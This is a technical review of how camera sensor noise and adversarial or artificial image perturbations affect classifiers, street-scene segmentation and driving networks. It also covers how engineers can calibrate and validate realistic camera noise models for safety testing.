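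| Training epsilon (grey levels) | Accuracy on clean images | L_infinity score | Average score for six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The L_infinity score and the average score against the other attacks both rise up to an epsilon of 4. From 8 to 16, the L_infinity score still rises but the average falls, so an engineer who looked only at L_infinity would pick a network that does worse against the other attacks. Kang and colleagues optimised the fog and snow to cause errors, and random versions of their attacks had little effect on the networks. The table therefore shows worst-case weather effects and can't be used to estimate error rates on a foggy road.

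### Random noise drawn from L_p balls

Adversarial training differs from ordinary noise training in the shape of the perturbation set and the search for the worst perturbation in it. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) skipped the search and added random perturbations from L_p balls to training images. They then tested the networks on 19 common corruptions.

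On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small photographs, training with random L_infinity noise of up to 5 grey levels lowered the average error rate on a corruption benchmark by 2.7 percentage points. Without the benchmark's four noise corruptions, the improvement was only 0.3 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has somewhat larger pictures, training with noise of up to 10 grey levels raised the error rate on the non-noise corruptions by 2.2 points. L_infinity noise gave the smallest gain in robustness relative to the loss of accuracy on clean images. Training with noise from balls with a low p, such as L_1, even protected networks better against random L_infinity noise than training with L_infinity noise did.

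Mixtures of noise drawn at random from L_0 (which limits the number of changed pixels), L_2 and L_infinity sets of various sizes worked much better. They reduced the average error rate on the CIFAR datasets by 13.0 points, and by 4.8 points for corruptions other than noise. On Tiny ImageNet, the reductions were 2.8 and 0.7 points.

Siedel and colleagues also found that robustness to random noise from one L_p ball transferred well to noise from the others, except L_0. They consider many of these tests redundant because the samples lie in much the same region. For random noise, the choice of norm therefore matters less than whether the noise changes a few pixels strongly or many pixels slightly.

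Barely visible noise raised the average error rate of one ordinary network on CIFAR-100 from 23.2% to about 26%. Training with almost any random noise except L_0 noise removed this weakness. On Tiny ImageNet, barely visible noise had a much smaller effect, with a relative increase in error rate of 1.4%.

### Perturbations that people select

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) use human judgment instead of an L_p norm to assess similarity. Their program generates altered versions of a picture and shows a person only those that the network mislabels. The person picks the ones that look most like the original, and the program generates new versions near them.

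They applied the method to handwritten-digit networks trained with bounds over L_infinity boxes of different sizes. For the smallest box, with an epsilon of about 5 grey levels, the fast gradient sign method never found an error, while the new search succeeded in 47% of cases. For the largest, with an epsilon of 51, the gradient method succeeded in 37% of cases and the new search in 83%. The comparison is uneven because the gradient method had to stay inside the box and the new search did not. The results confirm that images outside the box can remain easy for people and still mislead the network, but they don't refute the networks' L_infinity robustness.

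A second experiment more closely resembles incorrect white balance, a camera fault. Salamati and colleagues let the program change traffic-sign pictures only by darkening the red, green and blue channels, each by a single factor across the whole picture. On a network with 96.5% accuracy, the program found an error for every picture they tried. But it could darken the channels by any amount, so the success rate does not indicate how the network would respond to realistic colour errors.

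### When an L_p score can replace a direct test

An L_p score gives a reasonable first indication of how networks compare under independent pixel noise if they have similar designs and similar accuracy on clean images. L_2 is better than L_infinity for this. A direct test is usually better than either, because adding noise and counting errors is easier than searching for the worst perturbation. The L_p distance becomes more useful when errors are too rare to count.

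Robustness in an L_p norm is too irregularly linked to robustness against blur and compression to rely on. Adversarial training helped greatly with glass blur but slightly harmed performance with motion blur, so an engineer has to test each type. An L_p score is not a usable proxy for robustness to fog, haze, brightness and contrast, because the network with the better score may well perform worse under these disturbances. None of these experiments covered row patterns, hot pixels or HDR sensor noise.

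The experiments, from 2019 to 2023, used image classifiers, many of them on 32-by-32-pixel images. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, described earlier, supports the same conclusion for random perturbations but also used only classifiers. An object detector can miss a faint pedestrian while its other detections remain correct, and a classifier's accuracy does not capture this kind of error. Before using an L_p score for a current detector, a developer should therefore check whether the score ranks several versions of that detector in the same order as their missed detections under measured camera noise.

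## How do driving networks respond to realistic camera noise?

How a driving network responds to camera noise depends heavily on its task. Noise that ruins a network's labelling of a street scene may still leave a steering network able to complete its route. In the main published comparison, noise designed to resemble a camera's did less damage than plain Gaussian noise, but it was also much weaker. These experiments did not base the strength of their noise on sensor measurements, so their results are better for comparing networks than for predicting how often a car will err at night.

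### Segmentation of noisy street scenes

Kamann and Rother trained segmentation networks on clean Cityscapes images and tested them on 500 other Cityscapes images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the measure that Bär and colleagues used for attacks. If 100 pixels show a person and a network labels 80 pixels as "person", 60 of them correctly, the score for this class is 60/120, or 50%.

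For their camera-like noise, they convert each pixel value to another scale, add random numbers and convert the result back:

- new value = log₂(2^v + w × (L + C))

Here v is the old pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the severity. L and C are Gaussian random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The three colour channels of a pixel share one L, which produces grey grain, but each has its own C, which produces coloured specks.

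The logarithm is steeper for small numbers, so a given random number changes a black pixel about twice as much as a white one. This ratio is plausible, since the noise in the daylight example given earlier was 2.2 grey levels near black and 1.2 at white. However, the formula has no separate settings for a sensor's gain and read noise. It also treats the errors of neighbouring pixels as independent, although demosaicing and denoising make them correlated.

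The table below gives the mIoU of three networks in per cent. Xception-71 is a version of DeepLabv3+. GSCNN had the best score on clean images of all 12 networks tested. The noise scores and signal-to-noise ratios are averages over the first three of five severities. Kamann and Rother left out the other two because noise was so harmful. The ratios appear to be in decibels.

| Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Xception-71 | GSCNN | DilatedNet |
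|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.6 | 80.9 | 68.6 |
| Impulse | 8.6 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian | 10.0 | 14.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| Shot | 10.7 | 19.4 | 6.8 | 18.4 |
| Speckle | 13.8 | 41.2 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Camera-like | 17.8 | 50.2 | 29.7 | 35.4 |

Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of accuracy on noisy ones. GSCNN scores 12 points higher than DilatedNet on clean images but lower under every type of noise. In Xception-71, a component that an automatic search had selected for its performance on clean images raised the clean score from 78.6% to 78.8% but lowered the score under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 7.3%.

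Xception-71 seems to perform far better with camera-like noise than with Gaussian noise, but the Gaussian noise was about 8 decibels stronger relative to the signal, or roughly two and a half times as strong. Even its mildest level was stronger than the third level of the camera-like noise. All three networks also perform better at higher signal-to-noise ratios, whatever the type of noise, so strength alone could explain the order of the scores.

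A fairer comparison would use the two camera-like noise levels that the averages omit. Their signal-to-noise ratios, 10.8 and 7.1, are close to the 9.9 and 6.8 of the second and third Gaussian levels. If Xception-71 still did much better under camera-like noise at those levels, the advantage would come from the shape of the noise.

The ratios also show how extreme some of these tests are. The mildest camera-like noise is about 9% of the signal, close to the 8% for a mid-grey pixel in the earlier night example. The three Gaussian levels range from 22% to 46%.

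Gaussian noise may still be useful for ranking networks, since the 12 networks' scores under Gaussian and camera-like noise have a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same order). But it can mislead developers about a particular design. DeepLabv3+ has a module that combines image features at several scales. Removing it from Xception-71 raised the score under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 18.5% but lowered it under camera-like noise from 50.2% to 44.7%. The strength of the noise probably matters more here than its type, because the version without the module also did best under speckle noise at the third severity level and above. A developer who tested only with strong Gaussian noise might remove a module that helps in milder noise.

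The same severity level can also produce different noise strengths on different datasets. The first three levels of Gaussian noise had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 15.5 on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, compared with 10.0 on Cityscapes, probably because the PASCAL VOC pictures are brighter. Xception-71 lost 20 points to the noise on PASCAL VOC, after being retrained for that dataset, compared with 64 on Cityscapes.

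Kamann and Rother also used an optical design program to simulate the blur of a real lens, which increases towards the edges of the image. This blur lowered Xception-71's score by only about 2 points, compared with 18 for Gaussian blur, although the two may again have differed in strength. Kamann and Rother applied one corruption at a time, whereas a real camera blurs the image and adds noise at the same time. The loss from blur and noise together may differ from the sum of their separate losses, as it did for obstruction and windscreen distortion.

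### From labelled images to simulated driving

A wrong label matters for safety only if it changes what the car does. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) therefore tested both perception and driving in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, as Ceccarelli and Secci did. They used 32 types of perturbation, selected from 38 in the research literature. They rejected perturbations that would make the correct action unclear even to a person, such as turning the picture upside down.

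One network, SegFormer, labelled the pixels of computer-generated street scenes. The other, DAVE-2, is a small network that converts a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, it attempted ten roads at five severities of each perturbation, making 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

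The table below shows some of the results. The segmentation score is the intersection over union (from 0 to 1), averaged over classes and severities.

| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
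| Speckle noise | 0.58 | 88% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 66% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Noise was among the most harmful perturbations for segmentation but among the least harmful for driving. The four types of random noise caused 15 failures in 200 drives in Udacity and 2 in 200 in Donkey Car. Snow hardly affected segmentation but ended most drives in Udacity. The segmentation score and the success rate in Udacity were almost unrelated across the 31 perturbations with results for both tasks (rank correlation of about 0.05).

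The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of driving, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks that were given different images. A steering network may need only the rough position of the road, which remains visible in heavy noise. A segmentation network has to classify every pixel correctly, including those of small, distant objects. Noise might have caused more failures if SegFormer's output had been used to steer a car.

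The success rate also doesn't reflect poor driving in drives that succeed. The jitter score measures how quickly the car's distance from the middle of the lane changes, relative to the lane's width. In Udacity, successful drives had a jitter score of 44.8% under Gaussian noise, compared with 2.8% on clean images. Five of the seven failures under Gaussian noise were timeouts rather than lane departures.

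The results differed between simulators. Changes in contrast caused 5 failures in Udacity and 24 in Donkey Car, while snow caused 35 in Udacity and 2 in Donkey Car. The researchers trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, so the differences could come from the images, the vehicle or the training. Whatever the cause, a success rate from one simulator can't replace a road test.

### A test car on a public street

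In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the camera images of a moving Volkswagen Passat. Their steering network, again based on DAVE-2, drove the car at 20 km/h along a street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings. They had 41 camera perturbations at five severities, although the results section counts 42. The study also covers laser scanners with a different driving program.

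They first applied every perturbation to a recording of 3,840 images and compared the network's steering commands with those for the clean images. They then checked whether the car's computer could apply each perturbation within 33 milliseconds, roughly the time between two frames. Five perturbations, including fog, rain and Poisson noise, were too slow for the road test. The road test therefore omitted the most relevant of the five noise perturbations, since Poisson noise is the closest to a camera's shot noise.

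The tests in the car started at the highest severity and moved to a lower one only after a failure. Of the 36 perturbations tested, 15 ended a drive at one or more severities. The next table compares results on the recording with results on the road for some of these perturbations. The squared steering error is averaged over all severities. The largest change is the biggest difference from the steering-wheel angle for the clean image, and the last column gives the outcome at the highest severity.

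| Perturbation | Average squared steering error | Largest change in steering | Outcome on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 0.02 | 90° | Completed |
| Impulse noise | 0.10 | 116° | Completed |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 131° | Completed |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 168° | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | Oversteered |
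| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | Oversteered |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 170° | Completed |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | Completed |
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 370° | Steering too erratic to start |

Gaussian noise, the high-pass filter and pixelation all had an average squared error of 0.10, but the car completed the route only under Gaussian noise. Raindrops had an error eight times as large and did not end the drive. JPEG compression was more dangerous than any of the three noise types tested on the road, as it was in the Udacity simulator. It caused failures at the three highest severities. A carmaker that compresses its camera images may therefore have more reason to test compression than fine-grained noise.

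Squared steering error on the recording partly predicted failure on the road, with a rank correlation of 0.56 across all combinations of perturbation and severity that the researchers could compare. They also report that none of the five worst combinations on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This lack of overlap is less informative than it looks, because the published table gives one outcome per combination and 36 combinations failed. If the researchers drove each combination only once, all 36 tied for the worst failure rate, and any choice of five among them is arbitrary.

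Squared steering error can't predict failures reliably because it ignores the direction of an error and how long it lasts. Suppose two perturbations both shift the steering command by a typical amount s in each frame, so their squared error is the same. If the shifts are random and independent, they largely cancel, and their average over 30 frames, or one second, is only about s/√30 ≈ 0.18s. If every shift is to the right, the average remains s and the car drifts towards parked cars.

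Noise that changes from frame to frame probably shifts the steering mostly at random, whereas blur or pixelation may distort every view of a bend in a similar way. This would explain why the car got through Gaussian noise but not pixelation, although the researchers did not test this explanation. Feedback makes a lasting error worse, because once the car has drifted, its camera records the street from positions that were rare in the training data, and the next steering command may be even worse.

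A completed drive is weak evidence that noise is harmless, because the car drove a short route at low speed and the network did not have to recognise pedestrians or traffic lights. The car also swayed noticeably in some successful drives. Its average distance from the reference path was 0.93 under Gaussian noise and 1.10 under impulse noise, compared with 0.35 under snowflakes at the one severity where it finished the route.

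In a final experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested driving under real disturbances: mud on the windscreen, raindrops, low sun and a wet road. They ran three drives in each condition, and the original network completed 1 of the 12. A second version, trained on the original images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each, completed all 12. So even crude perturbations can prepare a network for some real ones. The comparison has two weaknesses, though. The second version had twice as many training images, and both versions were trained and tested on the same street. Neither version drove at night, when sensor noise matters most.

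### A driving model that explains its plans

Newer driving systems include vision-language-action models, which produce text and a driving plan from camera images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested one of these models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters. It plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points and gives a short reason, such as keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead.

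They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes and measured the average distance between the planned points and the correct path. They also recorded how often the explanation's wording changed and how often the planned path moved more than 5 metres, in L_2 norm, from the path for the clean image.

| Noise (grey levels) | Average path error | Explanation changed | Path moved by more than 5 m |
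|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Noise of 10 grey levels had no statistically significant effect on this model's average path error. If the result holds for real sensor noise, the much weaker noise of a camera in daylight should also have little effect on average path error.

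The deviation in the last column is one norm over all 64 points of a path together, so it reaches about 5 metres if every point moves by only 63 centimetres (0.63 × √64 ≈ 5). It therefore does not support the interpretation of Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who regard this column as the most serious result and write that a deviation of more than 5 metres is enough to leave several lanes at motorway speed. The formula also explains how 70.6% of paths could exceed the limit while the average path error rose by only 30 centimetres. A path can also change without getting worse, for example if the model passes an obstacle a little earlier.

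They also fitted a straight line to the path error, with a slope of about 5 centimetres per 10 grey levels of noise. The measured error rises faster as the noise increases: by 6 centimetres from 10 to 30 grey levels, 9 from 30 to 50, and 14 from 50 to 70. The line therefore overestimates how much the error grows when the noise is weak.

Noise affected some driving tasks more than others, which an average over all scenes does not show. The model was most accurate when following another vehicle, with an error of 1.75 metres on clean images, but noise increased this error by up to 34 centimetres, one of the largest increases among the tasks. Scenes with stop signals had the largest increase, at 36 centimetres. In one failure under the strongest noise, the model's explanation changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to staying in lane because nothing needed attention.

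Changes in the explanation could serve as an alarm. When the explanation changed, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average in the L_2 norm, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. With noise of 10 grey levels, the alarm would detect 79% of the paths that moved by more than 5 metres and give a false alarm for 4% of the others. With noise of 70 grey levels, it would detect 63% and give a false alarm for 27%. But the alarm compares the noisy image with a clean copy, which a car on the road does not have.

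None of six simple methods for smoothing the image before it reaches the model, including median filters and JPEG compression, produced a statistically significant improvement. They reduced large deviations but increased small ones, so always applying such a filter could make driving worse in good conditions.

This study used recorded images, so the model's planned path never affected the images it received next. We therefore can't tell from the results whether small errors would build up, as they did in the test car, or cancel out.

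### How close was the noise to a real camera's?

The researchers chose their severities in different ways. Kamann and Rother modelled their noise on how cameras generally behave but did not fit it to a particular camera. Priyadershi and Frtunikj chose four round numbers as severities. For the simulator study, Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just below that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. The Passat study used the same library and its severities.

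Setting severities by eye keeps the scene recognisable to a person at every level, so the correct action should remain clear. But it makes perturbations hard to compare. A person can see through much heavier grain than a camera normally produces, so level 5 Gaussian noise may never occur on the road, while level 5 raindrops may occur in any downpour. An engineer therefore can't conclude that one perturbation is a greater risk than another just because it ends more drives at the same level.

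The noise in all four studies also lacked features of real sensor noise. The researchers added it to finished images, so no ISP had smoothed it, spread it to neighbouring pixels or changed its strength with the tone curve. They did not simulate the extra noise in the brightness bands where an HDR sensor switches between readings, or the fixed-pattern noise of a hot sensor.

The fixed pattern may matter especially for a steering network, because any steering error it causes could persist from frame to frame instead of cancelling out. The Passat's success under Gaussian noise redrawn for each frame therefore does not show that the same network would stay on course with a sensor at 100 °C.

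## What does it take to build and validate a camera noise model for testing?

To build a camera noise model, engineers need raw images from the camera, a way to add noise before the image signal processor (ISP), and a correction for noise already in their recordings. They then have to compare the model with real images, checking both the noise statistics and the network's errors. Researchers have published examples of most of these steps, usually with consumer or industrial cameras. In one of the few direct comparisons with a person detector, a wrong gain setting distorted the result more than missing noise did.

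### Measuring the camera

A tester first needs raw images, which a carmaker may have to request from the camera's supplier. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, calibrated consumer cameras with two kinds of raw image. They took flat-field frames of a white sheet of paper on an evenly lit wall, which gave them the system gain. They took bias frames in a dark room with the lens covered, using the shortest exposure. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) adds dark frames, taken with a long exposure and no light, to measure dark current.

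In the bias frames, Wei and colleagues found three features that the Poisson-Gaussian model leaves out. The average reading differed from the black level (the value the camera's files list for zero light) by an amount that varied between colours, so very dark pictures take on a colour cast when the camera amplifies them. Each row also had its own random offset, and the remaining read noise had more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

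Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, describe a calibration that needs only a colour chart. They record bursts of raw images at several gains and exposure times and calculate each pixel's mean and variance over time. Comparing a pixel with itself avoids errors from the lens, which can make one side of a colour patch brighter than the other. The different gains let them separate noise that arises before the amplifier from noise that arises after it:

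- dark variance = gain² × variance before the amplifier + variance after the amplifier

Suppose the dark variance is 5 squared digital steps at a gain of 1 and 65 at a gain of 4. The difference of 60 is 4² − 1² = 15 times the variance from noise before the amplifier, so that variance is 4 and the variance from noise after the amplifier is 1. At a gain of 8, the dark variance should then be 8² × 4 + 1 = 257, which the tester can check with another burst.

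Neither calibration includes the temperature sweep needed for a car's camera. The tester also needs several cameras of the same model, since each has its own noise pattern and defective pixels. If ten randomly chosen units all meet a noise limit, the tester can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of production meets it. Raising that share to 95% takes 59 passing units with no failures.

Five cameras, five temperatures, six gains and ten light levels make 1,500 combinations. Recording 100 frames of each at 30 frames per second takes only about 83 minutes. Heating and cooling the cameras would probably take much longer.

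### Adding noise before the ISP

Because the ISP correlates the noise of neighbouring pixels, the most reliable method is to add noise to raw recordings and process them with the car's own ISP. Most driving datasets contain only finished pictures, so testers may have to reconstruct approximate raw images:

1. Undo the tone curve, so that pixel values are again proportional to light.
2. Undo the colour correction and white balance.
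3. Keep only the colour that the filter mosaic would have recorded at each pixel.
4. Add shot noise, read noise and fixed patterns.
5. Process the result with the ISP.

*Practical Blind Image Denoising via Swin-Conv-UNet and Data Synthesis* (2022) uses a similar sequence to create training images for a denoising network. It also notes that enlarging an image correlates the errors of neighbouring pixels, while shrinking it makes the noise depend less on brightness. If the car's software rescales images for its perception network, the tester must therefore add the noise before that step.

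An ISP also discards information that no inversion can recover. All areas brighter than the sensor's limit become equally white, so their original brightness is unknown. Denoising is also hard to reverse, so *SemiISP/SemiIE* (2025) leaves the denoiser out of its invertible ISP. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) avoids a separate inversion by training one ISP network that works in both directions. This helps researchers who can choose their ISP, but carmakers have to test the ISP installed in the car.

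Testers can also start from computer-generated scenes. *TaCOS* (Yan and Dansereau, 2024) adds calibrated noise to images from a game engine. These images have no sensor noise of their own, but the tester has to make the scenes realistic enough for the network.

### Correcting for noise that is already present

Real recordings contain noise before the tester adds any. If a raw image has noise of 3 digital steps and the tester adds another 5 to imitate a noisier camera, the total is √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 steps. The tester should therefore add only the missing variance:

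- variance to add = target variance V − existing variance V₀

In the example, this is 25 − 9 = 16, so the right amount of added noise is 4 steps.

A change in brightness requires one more step, because multiplying an image by a factor p multiplies its variance by p². The variance to add is then V − p²V₀. Yoshimura and colleagues derive a general version that also covers changes in gain. For a sensor with a read noise of 3 electrons, the calculation gives:

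| Change in signal (electrons) | Variance after scaling | Target variance | Variance to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 500 | 252 | 509 | 257 |
| 1,000 to 100 | 10 | 109 | 99 |
| 100 to 200 | 436 | 209 | −227 |

The correction matters most for moderate darkening. A tester who halved the brightness and added the full target variance of 509 would make the noise 22% too strong. If the tester reduced the brightness to one tenth, the same mistake would make the noise only about 5% too strong.

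The last row is impossible, because independent noise can't have a negative variance. Yoshimura and colleagues set negative variances to zero and acknowledge that strong brightening then leaves the wrong amount of noise. Testers should therefore start with well-lit recordings. They can also average several frames of a motionless scene, which divides the variance of the random noise by the number of frames.

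Artificial blur creates a similar error. Real motion blur spreads the light before the sensor measures it, so the image has full shot noise and read noise. Averaging three neighbouring pixels in a recorded image blurs the noise as well. In a uniform area with 100 electrons per pixel and a read noise of 3 electrons, this reduces the noise variance from 109 to 36, so the tester has to add noise with a variance of 73.

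Compressed video is harder to correct, because compression removes some of the noise and makes the rest correlated. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) added Gaussian noise to ten driving clips from an action camera. The camera had already compressed the video, and Aher had reduced it to a third of its original width and height. Three clips were recorded at night and already had visible noise, so the same severity level can produce different total noise by day and by night. Aher then compressed the noisy clips again when saving them, which changed the added noise.

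### From severity levels to driving conditions

A calibrated model can define severity levels by physical conditions, whereas DRIVE-C's five levels are points on an arbitrary scale from 0.08 to 0.75. With the same lens and type of lighting, the number of electrons a pixel collects is proportional to scene illuminance (the light falling on the scene) and exposure time. Suppose a pixel showing a grey coat collects 2,000 electrons at 100 lux in 10 milliseconds. At 1 lux and 30 milliseconds, it collects 2,000 × 1/100 × 3 = 60. With a read noise of 3 electrons, the combined shot and read noise is about 8.3 electrons, or 14% of the signal. The tester would then add the dark current measured at the chosen temperature.

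Priyadershi and Frtunikj set their two fog levels to imitate visibility of about 500 and 100 metres, but they did nothing similar for noise.

The simulation has to include the camera's exposure control, as an experiment in *Making the Discrete Continuous* by Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) shows. They darkened raw images of 500 brightly lit people in steps, adding noise to match the sensor, and tested how well a detector that works directly on raw images found the people. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed people, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. In one series they kept the gain constant, so the images became darker, and in the other they raised it to compensate, as a camera's automatic control would.

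| Average electrons per pixel | Score with unchanged gain | Score with raised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 235 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At 11 electrons, raising the gain quadruples the detector's score, so most of the loss with unchanged gain comes from the detector's poor response to dark input. A tester who forgot the exposure control would wrongly attribute this loss to noise.

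The experiment also illustrates why a noise model is useful even when real night images are available. The synthetic series used the same 500 people at every light level, whereas the people in the real images differed in size and surroundings from one brightness group to another. The real dataset also had too few very dark examples to subdivide the group with 3 to 34 electrons per pixel. The same detector scored 0.32 on that group and 0.28 on the brightest group, but given these limits, the scores are weak evidence that darkness does no harm.

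To estimate how often the network errs in use, the tester weights each condition by its frequency in the operational design domain (ODD). The numbers in this example are invented:

| Condition | Share of driving | Missed pedestrians | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 0.1% | 0.070% |
| Lit road at night | 25% | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| Unlit road, cool sensor | 4.5% | 4% | 0.180% |
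| Unlit road, hot sensor | 0.5% | 10% | 0.050% |

The weighted miss rate is 0.425%. A simple average of the four rates would be 3.65%, almost nine times as high. The weighted rate does not show how high the risk is on unlit roads, which make up 5% of driving but 54% of the misses, so the tester should report the four separate rates too. If pedestrians are more common in some conditions than in others, the tester should weight each rate by its share of pedestrian encounters instead of its share of driving.

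### Which errors persist from frame to frame

For video, the simulation has to draw new shot noise for every frame but keep the camera's fixed pattern the same from frame to frame. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* estimates this pattern by averaging bias frames. Averaging 100 frames reduces random noise of 3 electrons to 0.3, so a fixed offset of 1 electron becomes clearly visible. Each simulated camera should have its own pattern, which should change gradually as the sensor warms up.

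Some errors fit neither category. Wei and colleagues mention silicon defects that randomly capture and release charge. A pixel with such a defect can jump between two levels and may keep the same error for several frames. The ISP can also carry noise from one frame to the next if it reduces noise by combining successive frames. In that case, the tester has to process the whole raw video in order, because frames processed separately would have the wrong noise.

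### Comparing the statistics

The tester should compare the finished model's output with real captures not used for calibration. The most basic check is whether the noise variance matches at every brightness. Yan and Dansereau photographed a chart of grey bars with an industrial camera and recreated the chart in their simulator. In their plot, the variances of real and synthetic pixels match well across the brightness range.

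A noise model can match the measured variance and still get the correlation between pixels wrong. A simple way to check is to average the noise across each row. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 electrons, the averages of 1,920-pixel rows should have a standard deviation of only 3/√1,920 ≈ 0.07 electrons. If the measured value is 0.3, the sensor must also have about 0.29 electrons of row noise, which a model with independent pixels would miss. The tester should repeat the correlation checks on the finished images.

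Extreme noise values need a separate check because they barely affect the variance. In a 1,920 by 1,080 raw frame, Gaussian noise exceeds five standard deviations in about one pixel. If real dark frames have 200 such pixels, the model produces too few isolated bright dots, which a detector might confuse with distant lights. Wei and colleagues scored how well different distributions fit the read noise, with 1 being a perfect fit. In one example, a Gaussian distribution scored 0.886 and their long-tailed distribution scored 0.972.

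They also tested which model best prepares a denoising network for real noise. The table gives the network's output quality in decibels on real dark photographs, with columns for how much darker the photographs were than the references. Noise Flow is a neural network that learns to generate noise from pairs of noisy and clean photographs.

| Noise used to train the denoiser | 100 times darker | 250 times darker | 300 times darker |
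|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian approximation of the Poisson-Gaussian model | 40.44 | 35.67 | 32.26 |
| Noise Flow | 41.11 | 36.97 | 32.38 |
| Wei and colleagues' full model | 42.75 | 40.60 | 36.46 |
| Real noise | 42.76 | 40.59 | 36.48 |

The full model was practically as good as real noise. In the darkest photographs, the simpler Gaussian model left a mean squared error about 2.6 times as large. Modelling the colour cast helped most in those photographs, adding 1.73 decibels, while modelling row noise added only 0.04. The decibel score measures only average pixel error, so row noise could still harm a driving network.

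Learned generators could in principle reproduce effects that no engineer has thought to model, but *Learning Physics-Informed Noise Models from Dark Frames for Low-Light Raw Image Denoising* (2023) reports that generators of Noise Flow's type do not reproduce the complex noise of low light well. The paper's own method is one of several newer ones that combine learning with a physical model. For safety tests, a generator also needs controls for gain and temperature, and testers should not trust it outside the conditions of its training data. A physical formula is easier to inspect, and testers can use it to predict noise at new settings, although they have to check these predictions too.

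### Comparing the network's failures

Even a model with small statistical errors may be unsuitable if the network is sensitive to exactly those errors. Pais and colleagues therefore compared their detector's scores on real and synthetic dark images. They paired brightly lit people with people of similar size in real low-light images, then darkened the first group to match the second. They repeated this three times with different groups of 500 pairs:

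| Images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Real low light | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Darkened, with matched noise and gain | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Darkened, with matched gain but no added noise | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Darkened, with neither | 0.26 ± 0.01 |

Matched noise brought the score closer to the real one, but the gain had a larger effect. The scores agreed less closely when the researchers counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 75%. Real images then scored 0.24 and synthetic ones 0.29, so the synthetic test was somewhat too easy. Pais and colleagues suggest that people may have drawn less accurate boxes on the real dark images. Night scenes could also differ in other ways, such as glare or motion blur.

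With only three repetitions, overlapping error ranges are weak evidence that two scores are equal. If a detector misses about 10% of pedestrians, a tester needs roughly 1,700 pedestrians in each set to confirm, with 95% confidence, that the real and synthetic miss rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, and that is enough only if the measured rates are the same. Photographing the same motionless scenes in bright and dim light would make the comparison more precise, because the tester could match the results object by object.

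*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) also judges simulated images by an object detector's performance, and its method does not need exact copies of real scenes. It leaves sensor noise for future work. Yan and Dansereau used a simpler task, in which a conventional program matched points between successive frames. Three real cameras ranked in the same order as their simulated versions, although the simulated images gave more correct matches. The order of three cameras would agree by chance one time in six, and the program was not a neural network, so the result is weak evidence that simulation would rank cameras correctly for a pedestrian detector.

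### Photographs with controlled camera settings

Researchers can also test a noise model against public photographs taken at known settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures displayed on a screen in a dark room. The researchers varied the room lighting, shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting).

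Better accuracy on artificial corruptions did not carry over to the photographs in ImageNet-ES. Two strong augmentation methods, which alter training images digitally, raised a classifier's accuracy on a benchmark of artificial corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%.

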